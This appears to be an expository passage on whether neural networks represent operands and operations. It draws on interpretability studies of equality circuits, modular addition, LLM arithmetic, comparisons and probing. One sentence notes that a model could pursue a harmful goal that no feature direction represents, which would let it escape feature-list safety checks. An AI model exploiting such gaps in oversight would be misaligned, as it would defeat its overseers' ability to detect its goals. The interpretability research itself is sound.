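No state records whether the faces match. For example, the input 1, 1, 0, 1 stands for two diamonds, a frown and a smile. D1 is 1 because the shapes match. D2 is 0 because one pair matches and the other doesn't, so C is also 0.

Someone who knew only D1 and D2 could still work out whether the faces match. The shapes match but the pairs are not alike, so the faces must differ. In general, the faces match exactly when D1 and D2 are equal:

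| D1 (shapes match) | D2 (pairs are alike) | Do the faces match? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 0 | Yes |

If each item varies independently and takes each value half the time, neither D1 nor D2 alone carries any information about whether the faces match. Together they carry one bit, but nothing in the circuit takes both states as input. The circuit therefore doesn't use this information, and the pair of states fails the use condition.

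D1 carries one bit about whether the shapes match, but removing it wouldn't change any of the circuit's answers, because C only copies D2. The answer depends on whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, yet the circuit doesn't rely on an intermediate state for either. The inputs are still good candidates for representing the individual shapes and faces, since the gate that computes D2 uses all four of them.

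The correct answer is 1 exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. For example, the input 1, 1, 0, 1 contains three 1s, so the answer is 0. The gate could therefore solve the whole task by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even, without comparing shapes with each other or faces with each other.

### Could the vehicle be an operation?

Geiger and colleagues consider a different way to find a vehicle in this circuit. In the original circuit, a researcher can make the system behave as though the faces matched by setting the output of gate B2 to 1. The variant has no such state, but the researcher can get the same effect by replacing the gate that computes D2 with one that ignores the faces and outputs 1 if the shapes match. This works because, if the faces match, the pairs are alike exactly when the shapes match too.

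The proposal is to treat this *operation on the circuit* as the vehicle. Geiger and colleagues apply it to the shapes. When the circuit receives two diamonds, it represents, in a sense, that they match, because performing the operation for "the shapes match" wouldn't change what the circuit does.

We can apply the same test to the faces for the input 1, 1, 0, 1. The operation for "the faces match" would change the answer from 0 to 1. The operation for "the faces differ" installs a gate that outputs 1 only if the shapes differ. The shapes match, so the answer stays at 0. By this test, the circuit correctly represents that the faces differ.

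This test is too weak, because any device with the right answers would pass. If the gate stored its answers to the 16 possible inputs in a table, replacing that table with one for "the faces differ" would again leave the answer unchanged whenever the faces differed. The test therefore depends only on the device's outputs, but we wanted to know about the states that produce them.

It also gives the circuit too many contents. Since the answer depends only on whether the number of 1s is even, we could also describe the circuit as comparing the first shape with the first face and the second shape with the second face, then comparing the results. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the second shape and the second face are both 1. The operation for "these two have the same value" installs a gate that compares only the first shape with the first face. These are 1 and 0, so the answer is still 0. The circuit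 would then also represent that a diamond and a smile have the same value, which nobody would mention in explaining how it solves the task.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the variant implements the original algorithm in a minimal sense, because the operations give a researcher perfect control over it. But if an agent solved the task as the variant does, they doubt that we would want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the faces match. They think this reluctance reflects our expectation that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

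Suppose an engineer wants a light to come on when the faces match. In the original circuit, the engineer can connect the light to B2, but in the variant, the engineer must first add a gate that compares D1 with D2. The joint state of D1 and D2 would then have a consumer and could represent whether the faces match. Without the gate, we can work out from D1 and D2 whether the faces match, but the circuit doesn't use that information.

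### Does an adder represent addition?

So far we have looked for states that stand for operands or results. The operation itself raises a similar problem, because an adder adds whether or not any of its states stands for addition.

By Freiesleben's definition, the adder represents addition because it is active when the network adds and the network can't add without it. Both conditions resemble notions of representation that Ramsey rejects. A detector is also active on the right occasions, and people speak of tacit representation when something is responsible for an ability. On Ramsey's view, the adder is disposed to produce sums, and calling it a representation of addition explains nothing further.

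Freiesleben and Ramsey disagree less than they seem to, because Freiesleben ties concepts closely to abilities and isn't talking about mental representation. On this view, a child has learned the concept of addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen, though she may have learned it only for positive numbers. If "this part represents addition" just means that the network uses this part to add, Ramsey has no reason to deny it.

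The fact that a network performs an operation does not show that it has a state it could use to keep track of which operation it is performing. A computer processor does have such states. It reads instructions stored as patterns of bits, and one pattern makes it add while another makes it subtract. The pattern varies with the operation, the processor relies on it, and a memory fault can change it into the wrong one, so the pattern for addition is a good candidate for a vehicle that represents addition. The circuitry that does the adding is not a good candidate, because its wiring is the same whatever the instruction. In a language model, a function vector is more like the instruction than the circuitry.

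### Stored answers

A system that stores all its answers seems to need even less representation than an adder. A *look-up table*, a list that pairs each input with its output, can carry out any finite function. Some researchers have suggested that language models are huge look-up tables, with the entries spread through their weights and some randomness in how they select an output. Such a system would retrieve its answers without working them out. Yetman treats this proposal as the main rival to explaining language models in terms of representations.

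Yetman's main argument against this view is that a table gives no output for an input it doesn't list. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 12. Li and colleagues ran a relevant experiment in 2023. They trained a small model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on ordinary games. Its moves were legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a model trained with no lines of play removed.

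In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The model might have memorised the codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also changed all the pairings in a way that preserved the relations between colours. The model then scored 36%, against 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

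One reply is that a table could be approximate. Yetman imagines a translation system that groups English words by the letter pairs they contain. It has never seen "kitty", but the word shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the system gives the French for "kitten". Yetman answers that the system's word groups are plausibly learned representations of features of the input, so explaining the translation this way still appeals to representations.

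These tests provide good evidence against exact memorisation, but Yetman accepts that they don't necessarily show whether a network represents a feature. They also can't distinguish between the equality circuits. A table with 16 entries covers every possible input, which leaves no new cases to test, and it behaves identically to a circuit with a state for each pair.

Even a network that uses an exact look-up table has to represent the operands. To retrieve the answer to 3 × 4, it needs one state that depends on the 3 and another that depends on the 4, and it has to use both to find the right entry. Those states can meet the information and use conditions just as well as the states that feed an adder. The table only removes the need to represent the steps of the calculation, such as the multiplier's running totals.

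### Would a complete list of features explain a network?

Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to produce long lists of directions in activation space, then label each direction by the inputs that activate it. An ambitious version of this approach relies on the *strong feature hypothesis*, the claim that a network computes only with such directions and that each one stands for something people can understand on its own. If that were true, a long enough list would fully describe what the network does, and developers could check a model's safety by going through the list.

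There is considerable evidence that networks have directions for many features, but the cases in this section are reasons to doubt that they have one for every feature they respond to. For example, AlphaZero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because hundreds of continuations turned out slightly better on average. A state records which move it chose, but there may be no state that represents why that move was better, apart from the state of the whole search.

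Some states that do exist would also be hard to label. The multiplier that found 3 × 4 by repeated addition had a counter, which stood at 2 halfway through because two rounds were left. That number isn't a feature of the problem the user typed in. Someone who looked only at the inputs that produce this state would struggle to say what it stands for, although its role is obvious to anyone who knows the algorithm.

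A longer list of features isn't always a better description of a network. Suppose a network uses six directions, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and combines them as needed. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead produce nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". That list would be more detailed, but it would hide the fact that the network handles colour and shape separately.

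The chess program is the most worrying comparison for safety because a model might reliably pursue a harmful goal through many separate habits, just as the program reliably brought out its queen. If no direction represented the goal, a complete list of the model's directions would not include the goal.

### Looking for operations in the weights

If an operation can be present without a state that stands for it, it makes sense to look for operations directly. Activations are the results of a network's operations, while the weights determine what those operations are. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that divides up the weights instead of the activations. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for simpler vectors that add up to it:

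θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Many sets of vectors add up to θ, so the method also requires that each piece be as simple as possible and that the network need as few pieces as possible for any input. Braun and colleagues regard the resulting pieces as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", not as representations of properties of the input. They suggest that we could define features as the properties of the input that make the network use particular pieces.

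They tested the method on small networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One network had to pass five inputs through a layer of two neurons and then reconstruct them. The weights attached to an input matter only when that input is active, so there should be five pieces, one for each input. The method found all five, with directions that were almost exactly right (an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1) but sizes that were about a tenth too small.

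A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons in its middle layer. The network had to add each input's positive part to the input itself, so that 0.5 becomes 1 and −0.5 stays the same. Because there were too few neurons to give each input its own, the network spread each calculation over several neurons that it also used for others. The method still found a piece for each of the 100 calculations. Removing half of the pieces but keeping those for the active inputs usually changed the output only slightly. Removing the pieces for the active inputs as well changed it much more. The separation was imperfect because some pieces also performed part of the calculation for a second input.

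The same network shows that a method can find divisions that aren't there. The original method also split the weights leading *out* of the 50 neurons into about 100 pieces, one per input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, analysed the network again with an improved method and found that these weights act as a single block, which the network uses whatever the input. They attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen setting for how many pieces could be in use at once. If they are right, this block is an operation without a feature of its own. We can't tell which input is active from the fact that the block is in use, although we can from the states that pass through it.

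In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

They also had to guard against a decomposition that is really a look-up table. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each text in the training data, used only to reproduce the model's output on that text. A few pieces would then account for each output, but researchers would learn nothing from them about how the model works. To rule this out, the method requires that the pieces a text doesn't need be removable in *any* combination, not just all together. The language model's pieces met this requirement only partly. A brief search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces found ones whose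 removal changed the model's predictions moderately, but a search 16 times as long found combinations that changed them drastically.

Each of these pieces measures the activations along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. One piece was active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". When the researchers changed the direction it writes to, the model became much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". They describe the example as cherry-picked, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better. But it illustrates how finding an operation can help locate a vehicle, because the direction a piece reads from is a state with a known consumer. A researcher can then ask what information that state carries.

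The researchers could also trace which pieces influence which others, but they point out that this doesn't show how one piece's output depends on the outputs of the pieces before it. In the original equality circuit, the trace would connect both pairs to the final answer, but it wouldn't show whether the last gate compares the two results or does something else with them.

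## What have researchers found inside circuits that add and compare?

For a few circuits that do arithmetic, researchers know a good deal about how a component's output depends on its input. These circuits are the closest real counterparts of the inner adder and the equality gates, so we can check whether they have separate states for the operands and the result, and whether later components rely on those states.

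### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 112 + 1 is 0 and 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it hadn't just memorised its answers.

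The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* lies at the angle *wn*, where w = 2πk/113, and the network encodes this position as cos(wn) and sin(wn). Its attention heads and neurons then combine the positions of the two operands, *a* and *b*:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

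These two values give the position of the sum on the same circle. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score and outputs the answer with the highest score. Each circle contributes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the network can store them as weights.

To see why the right answer wins, we can write the total score as

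S(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is 113 and the sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. A cosine is never more than 1, and equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens only if p divides k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, p must then divide a + b − c, which means that c is the sum of a and b modulo p. Every term therefore equals 1 at the right answer and is below 1 at every other answer. The trained network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but the argument still works if all the weights are positive.

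A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with p = 113 the two closest wrong answers would score 0.998. More frequencies help because each one puts different wrong answers next to the right one. The table shows this for 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1, using frequencies 1 and 2.

| Answer c | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
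| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Nanda and colleagues found that their network uses five frequencies. For each frequency, they found two directions in the neurons' activations, ten in all, along which the activations follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These functions account for 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. When they kept only the part of the activations along these ten directions, the network's loss, a measure of its errors, fell by half. When they removed only that part, the network did worse than random guessing.

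So the operands and the result each have a state that carries the right information, and the network relies on those states. The input states also contain a sixth circle. A number's position on that circle identifies the number just as well as its position on the other five, but the rest of the network hardly uses it, so the sixth circle seems to fail the use condition.

The argument from task decomposition gives the same answer. The training task determines what the inputs and outputs stand for, and reading the ten directions as the position of a + b explains why the output weights select the right answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as representing numbers as rotations. It makes little difference whether we say a state stands for the number or the rotation, as with a number and its logarithm. But the circles alone don't show that the operation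 is addition. According to *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 113 has the same kind of circular structure, with 112 positions.

The network's answers alone would not have been enough to identify this circuit. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 rounds of training. It built the circles over the next 8,000 rounds, while its answers to those pairs stayed right. Nanda and colleagues detected the change by removing the five frequencies from the network's scores at different points in training. As this second period went on, removing them damaged the network's answers on the training pairs more and more.

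### The same circles, a different procedure

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the *Clock*. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but then used a different procedure, the *Pizza*.

A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two operands' positions. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10. Both pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line through the centre that joins 4 and 10. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on that line, so the network can work out the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on. In general, the midpoint is

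cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets gives the direction of half the sum, and the factor in front depends on the difference between the operands. If that factor is negative, the midpoint is on the same line but on the other side of the centre. If the operands are opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the factor is zero and the midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are.

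The network then converts the midpoint into the position of the full sum, multiplied by the size of that factor. Researchers can therefore tell the two procedures apart, because a Pizza network should give the right answer a lower score when the operands are nearly opposite. For one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Using only one of its circles, this network answered 32.8% of the problems correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the operands. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, while a Clock network with three circles answered every problem correctly.

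Both kinds of network therefore provide evidence that the operands are represented, but the evidence about what happens next differs. The Pizza network has an intermediate state for half the sum that the Clock lacks. Its state for the full sum also carries information about how far apart the operands are. That information only makes some right answers less secure, so we have no reason to say that the state represents the difference as well as the sum.

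The Pizza network's inputs contained three more circles. These alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%, compared with 99.7% for the three main ones. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles helped with nearly opposite pairs early in training and that the network later stopped using them. If so, the extra circles now fail Harding's use condition, but they might still count as representations on a historical theory such as Dretske's.

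Zhong and colleagues also found networks that don't exactly follow either procedure. Some placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a very different kind of network, an image generator, had learned to use the same trigonometric identities to add numbers it received as pictures.

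### Helices in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so they might do it quite differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly, respectively.

They found that these models encode a number as a *helix*, which combines a straight line with circles. Larger numbers are further along the line, and positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. For example, 36 and 46 share positions on the first three circles because they end in the same digit, but they differ on the line and the largest circle. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), had found a related split, with blocks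 of neurons mainly approximating the size of the answer and attention layers mainly computing properties such as whether it was even.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem such as 36 + 59 and recorded its state at the first number. They then ran it on a problem with a different first number, replaced the state at that number with the recorded one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The full state raised it by 8.34. A helix with only nine parts, fitted to the state, raised it by 7.21. The best general-purpose summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no real effect.

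The model also has a separate state for the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the operands' helices to the end of the problem. The blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In some layers, a helix for the sum described the model's state at the end of the problem better than a general-purpose summary three times as large.

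Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock procedure. They have better evidence that a state represents the sum than that the models use this procedure, because they couldn't isolate the step that combines the operands. A Pizza network also ends up with a state that gives the sum's position on a circle, so we can't infer from such a state how the network produced it. The argument from task decomposition doesn't depend on which procedure the network uses. If a component receives states for 36 and 59 and produces a state for 95, we can say that it adds even if we don't know how it does so.

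The helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the same size for dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. The helix may therefore be only part of what represents a number. The model may represent the same number in all these tasks but use other parts of its state in some of them.

### One algorithm or many rules of thumb?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a conclusion that seems incompatible with this one, although they too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They concentrated on Llama 3 8B and problems such as 226 − 68. Attention heads copy information about the operands and the operator to the end of the problem, where about 200 neurons in each of the later layers do most of the remaining computation. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions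 whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first operand is even. The model answers 158 because many such neurons each raise that answer's score a little.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They drew up a list of patterns and found that 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, the model's accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. They acknowledge that these patterns are easy for people to recognise but may not be the best way to divide up what the neurons do.

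The two accounts agree that the operands have states the model relies on. They also overlap, because a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 counts as a heuristic but also responds to one position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. If a model had many such neurons, one for each position on each circle, we could describe them as either a set of rules or an encoding of the sum on a helix.

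The two accounts still differ on whether a single state stands for the sum and is then used by later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions are good evidence that GPT-J has such a state. They found weaker evidence in Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied most. In the model Nikankin and colleagues studied most, a probe could read the answer accurately from about the middle layer onwards, but we would also expect this if many neurons were separately raising the right answer's score. So each account may be closer to the truth for a different model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that researchers still have no unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic.

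The difference matters when the model makes a mistake. If the model has a single state for the sum, we can ask whether that state was wrong, but if it uses a bag of heuristics, there may be no single state that was wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but that on average these neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. The model could give a wrong answer even if every neuron responded to a feature that was present.

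### A sum as a step towards another answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reports elements of both accounts in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers divided the model's activations into units, much as sparse autoencoders do, and traced how these units affect one another.

Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One computes an approximate sum, near 92, and the other uses the last digits of the two numbers to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. The second path includes a unit that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, like one entry in a memorised addition table. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1, so researchers can't rely on a model's own explanation to find out how it divides up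 a task.

The unit for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no explicit sums. In one, a list of academic references, Claude had to predict when volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is the kind of intelligible change that Cao asks for, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The unit's activity across different texts also supports Yetman's view that a representation should help explain behaviour in many tasks.

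It is less clear what the unit represents. We can infer the last digits of both operands from its activity, but the next step uses it to determine only the last digit of the sum. We could therefore see it as representing the pair of digits, or as part of the mechanism that computes the sum's last digit from the operands' last digits. The units that respond to each operand's last digit, and the unit for "the sum ends in 5", are clearer cases of representation.

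Claude's computation of (4 + 5) × 3 most resembles Ramsey's multiplier. The units for 4 + 5 normally make Claude more likely to answer 9. But when the text shows that there is another step, they also activate units that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. A step before the final output then uses a state for 9, and we need to read that state as 9 to understand why the answer is 27. The researchers traced which units influence which, and they call this evidence suggestive.

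### Comparing a year with every possible answer

A network that compares two numbers doesn't necessarily have a separate state for each. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave a small early language model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The war can't have ended before it began, so the next two digits should be above 32. On average, the model gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

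Several attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence. Blocks of neurons in the last few layers then raise the scores of later years. The ten most important neurons in one block together do the comparison roughly, though no single neuron does it alone.

To check that they had found the right circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the real sentence and gave the rest of the model one with a start year ending in 01. Valid years still led by 72.7 points. When they swapped the two sentences, invalid years led by 36.6 points.

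The start year is clearly an operand that the circuit receives and uses. The other operand is harder to find, because the circuit compares 32 with all the possible end years at once, and these years don't pass through it as states. They are possible outputs, and they enter the comparison through the weights that connect the model's neurons to the scores. The result has no separate state either. The comparison directly produces a pattern of scores, whereas the equality circuit had a gate whose output showed whether two faces matched.

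Even for the start year, we don't know exactly which aspect of the state is the vehicle. The heads' outputs put the years in order, which seems useful for comparing them. But the circuit must also be able to get the year in some other form, because the lead fell only to 64.7 points when Hanna and colleagues removed all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from those outputs. The circuit may even work like a look-up table that holds a memorised set of later years for each start year, though it would still need a state for the start year.

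The circuit also works in sentences about the price range of luxury goods, but it is active in some sentences where it shouldn't be. If a sentence gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still favours later years. This mistake isn't evidence that the state for the given year is wrong, because the circuit compares the years correctly but the sentence needs an earlier year.

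### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which both operands and the result have their own states. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width, where it has to start a new line if the next word won't fit. The input doesn't include the number of characters in each word or the width of a line, so the model has to work these out.

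In one example, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current line ends with "also called" after 42 characters, leaving 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line, though it wouldn't need to for a shorter word like "tin".

The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines. It represents each quantity as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions. An attention head can rotate one curve so that the two positions line up when the count is just below the width. The match is then strongest near the end of a line, whatever the width. If each quantity were represented as a single number, an attention head that multiplied them would get a larger result whenever either number was larger, which wouldn't show that the end of the line was near.

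One such head isn't enough, because its output is similar when there are 5 characters left and when there are 17. Several heads with different rotations jointly produce a state that differs between these cases and stands for the number of characters remaining. The model later combines this state with the length of the next word to determine whether to start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues tested these states by changing them. When they replaced the state for 42 characters with the average state for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Changing the state for the characters remaining also changed this prediction. Removing the dimensions that encode the count caused serious errors only where the next item was a line break, so the model doesn't seem to use them for much else.

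This is the best case so far for both approaches. The task divides into counting, finding the difference and checking whether the next word fits, and each step after the first uses a state from the one before. We need to read those states as character counts to understand why the model breaks its lines in the right places. The states also carry the right information, and the model uses it.

The study also describes a possible case of misrepresentation. Some heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the text without changing the length of the line, these heads also attended to the inserted characters, and the model often failed to start a new line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The researchers compare the effect of "@@" to a visual illusion. They suggest that the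 model misapplied something it learned from records of changes to computer code, where "@@" can mark the place to start counting.

If the inserted characters make the count wrong, the model has misrepresented the length of the line. Millière and Buckner's two-step test could check this more directly. The state might still be correct if it represents the number of characters since the model last started counting. But that number doesn't determine whether the next word will fit, so this interpretation explains less about how the model usually succeeds.

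### Do models compare the quantities we would compare?

Other language models can compare numbers without such curves. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), researchers asked a model for the larger of two two-digit numbers. They found directions that encode each number and a single direction in layer 15 that encodes which is larger. When they replaced the activation along this direction with its value from a prompt with the opposite result, the model's answer changed from the larger number to the smaller one. So this model had a separate state for which number was larger, unlike the circuit for years.

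A state can be well organised without being an operand. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that changing a model's state along a direction for magnitude in layer 5 affected its comparisons about four times as much as changing it along a random direction. Late layers also arranged numbers by size, but changing those arrangements had no similar effect. These arrangements may help the model predict other text about numbers, in which case they could represent magnitude relative to that task but not relative to the comparison.

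A model may also break a comparison into different parts than a person would describe. To decide whether 3 metres is longer than 250 centimetres, we might convert both to the same unit and compare them. We could instead compare the numbers and the units separately, then add the differences. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 3 is 1.92 below 250, but a metre is 2 above a centimetre, so 3 metres is 0.08 above 250 centimetres and therefore longer.

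*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested both possibilities in the model Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers controlled its answers best by changing states that matched the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Changing states that matched the two overall lengths worked better than chance, but less well. The model may therefore represent the lengths to some extent, but researchers who looked only for them would miss the states that affect its answers more.

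## What does it show if a probe can read a feature?

Researchers who study circuits like these often begin by training a probe to predict a feature from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the feature. This is the first of Harding's conditions for representation, but it is very easy to meet.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer of a language model carries information about parts of speech. They run the model on sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and record the layer's activations at each word as a list of numbers, *h*. They then train a probe to predict the label from h, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define a linear probe as one that gives the labels the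 probabilities

p = softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix A has one row of weights for each label. Multiplying A by h gives each label a score, b adds a constant to each score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable. The researchers then test the probe on words they left out of its training.

A linear probe for two labels consists of a direction in activation space and a threshold along it. In the equality network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compare the shapes. Both have zero activation if the shapes match, and one has an activation of 1 if the shapes differ. A probe that adds the two activations and outputs "match" when the total is below 0.5 would always be correct.

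A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the activations carry information about the feature, or about something correlated with it in those examples. If the probe is linear, its accuracy also shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract this information.

### Why success is cheap

If a circuit's answer depends on a feature, its inputs must carry information about that feature. No later layer can carry more of this information than the input does. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can therefore learn any task from a layer that loses no information about the input.

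A flexible probe may even compute something that the network doesn't. For example, the variant of the equality circuit had no state for whether the faces match, although this could be worked out from its states D1 and D2. A linear probe could not reliably do so. A probe with its own layer of neurons could learn to check whether D1 and D2 are equal, and it would always be right, but only by acting as the gate that the circuit lacks.

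### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech labels. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the label of each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

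A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the layer to 10 neurons, the probe still scored 97.2% on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

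Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second. The probes may have done better on the first layer only because it made individual words easier to identify.

The control-task method assumes that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a probe of a different design scored 74.5% on a control task even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. One reason to doubt the assumption is that a control label depends only on the word, so a layer that identifies the word also carries the label.

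Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the remedy for overly powerful probes, but researchers now adapt these tasks to the particular shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Transplants of early states succeeded more often than transplants of late ones, so a probe could have done well just by reading a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

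### Information that a reader can use

Another remedy is to change what we measure. Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with an encrypted document, which carries exactly as much information about its topic as the original does. They use a measure called *V-information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and which counts only what a chosen family of readers, V, can extract. The uncertainty about a feature Y that remains for these readers once they have a state R is

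H_V(Y|R) = inf E[−log₂ f(R)(Y)],

where f(R)(Y) is the probability that reader f gives to the correct value of the feature. E is the average over examples, and "inf" means that we take the lowest average that readers in V can reach or approach. The usable information is the amount by which having the state reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible reader, but if V contains only linear probes, it can be zero even when the mutual information is not. For example, the two shapes in the equality circuit jointly carry one bit of information about whether they match. By this measure, the best a linear probe can do with the two inputs is to give "match" and "differ" a probability of one half each, so the usable information is zero. After the two neurons have compared the shapes, the usable information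 is one bit. Computation can therefore make information usable even though it can't create mutual information about the input.

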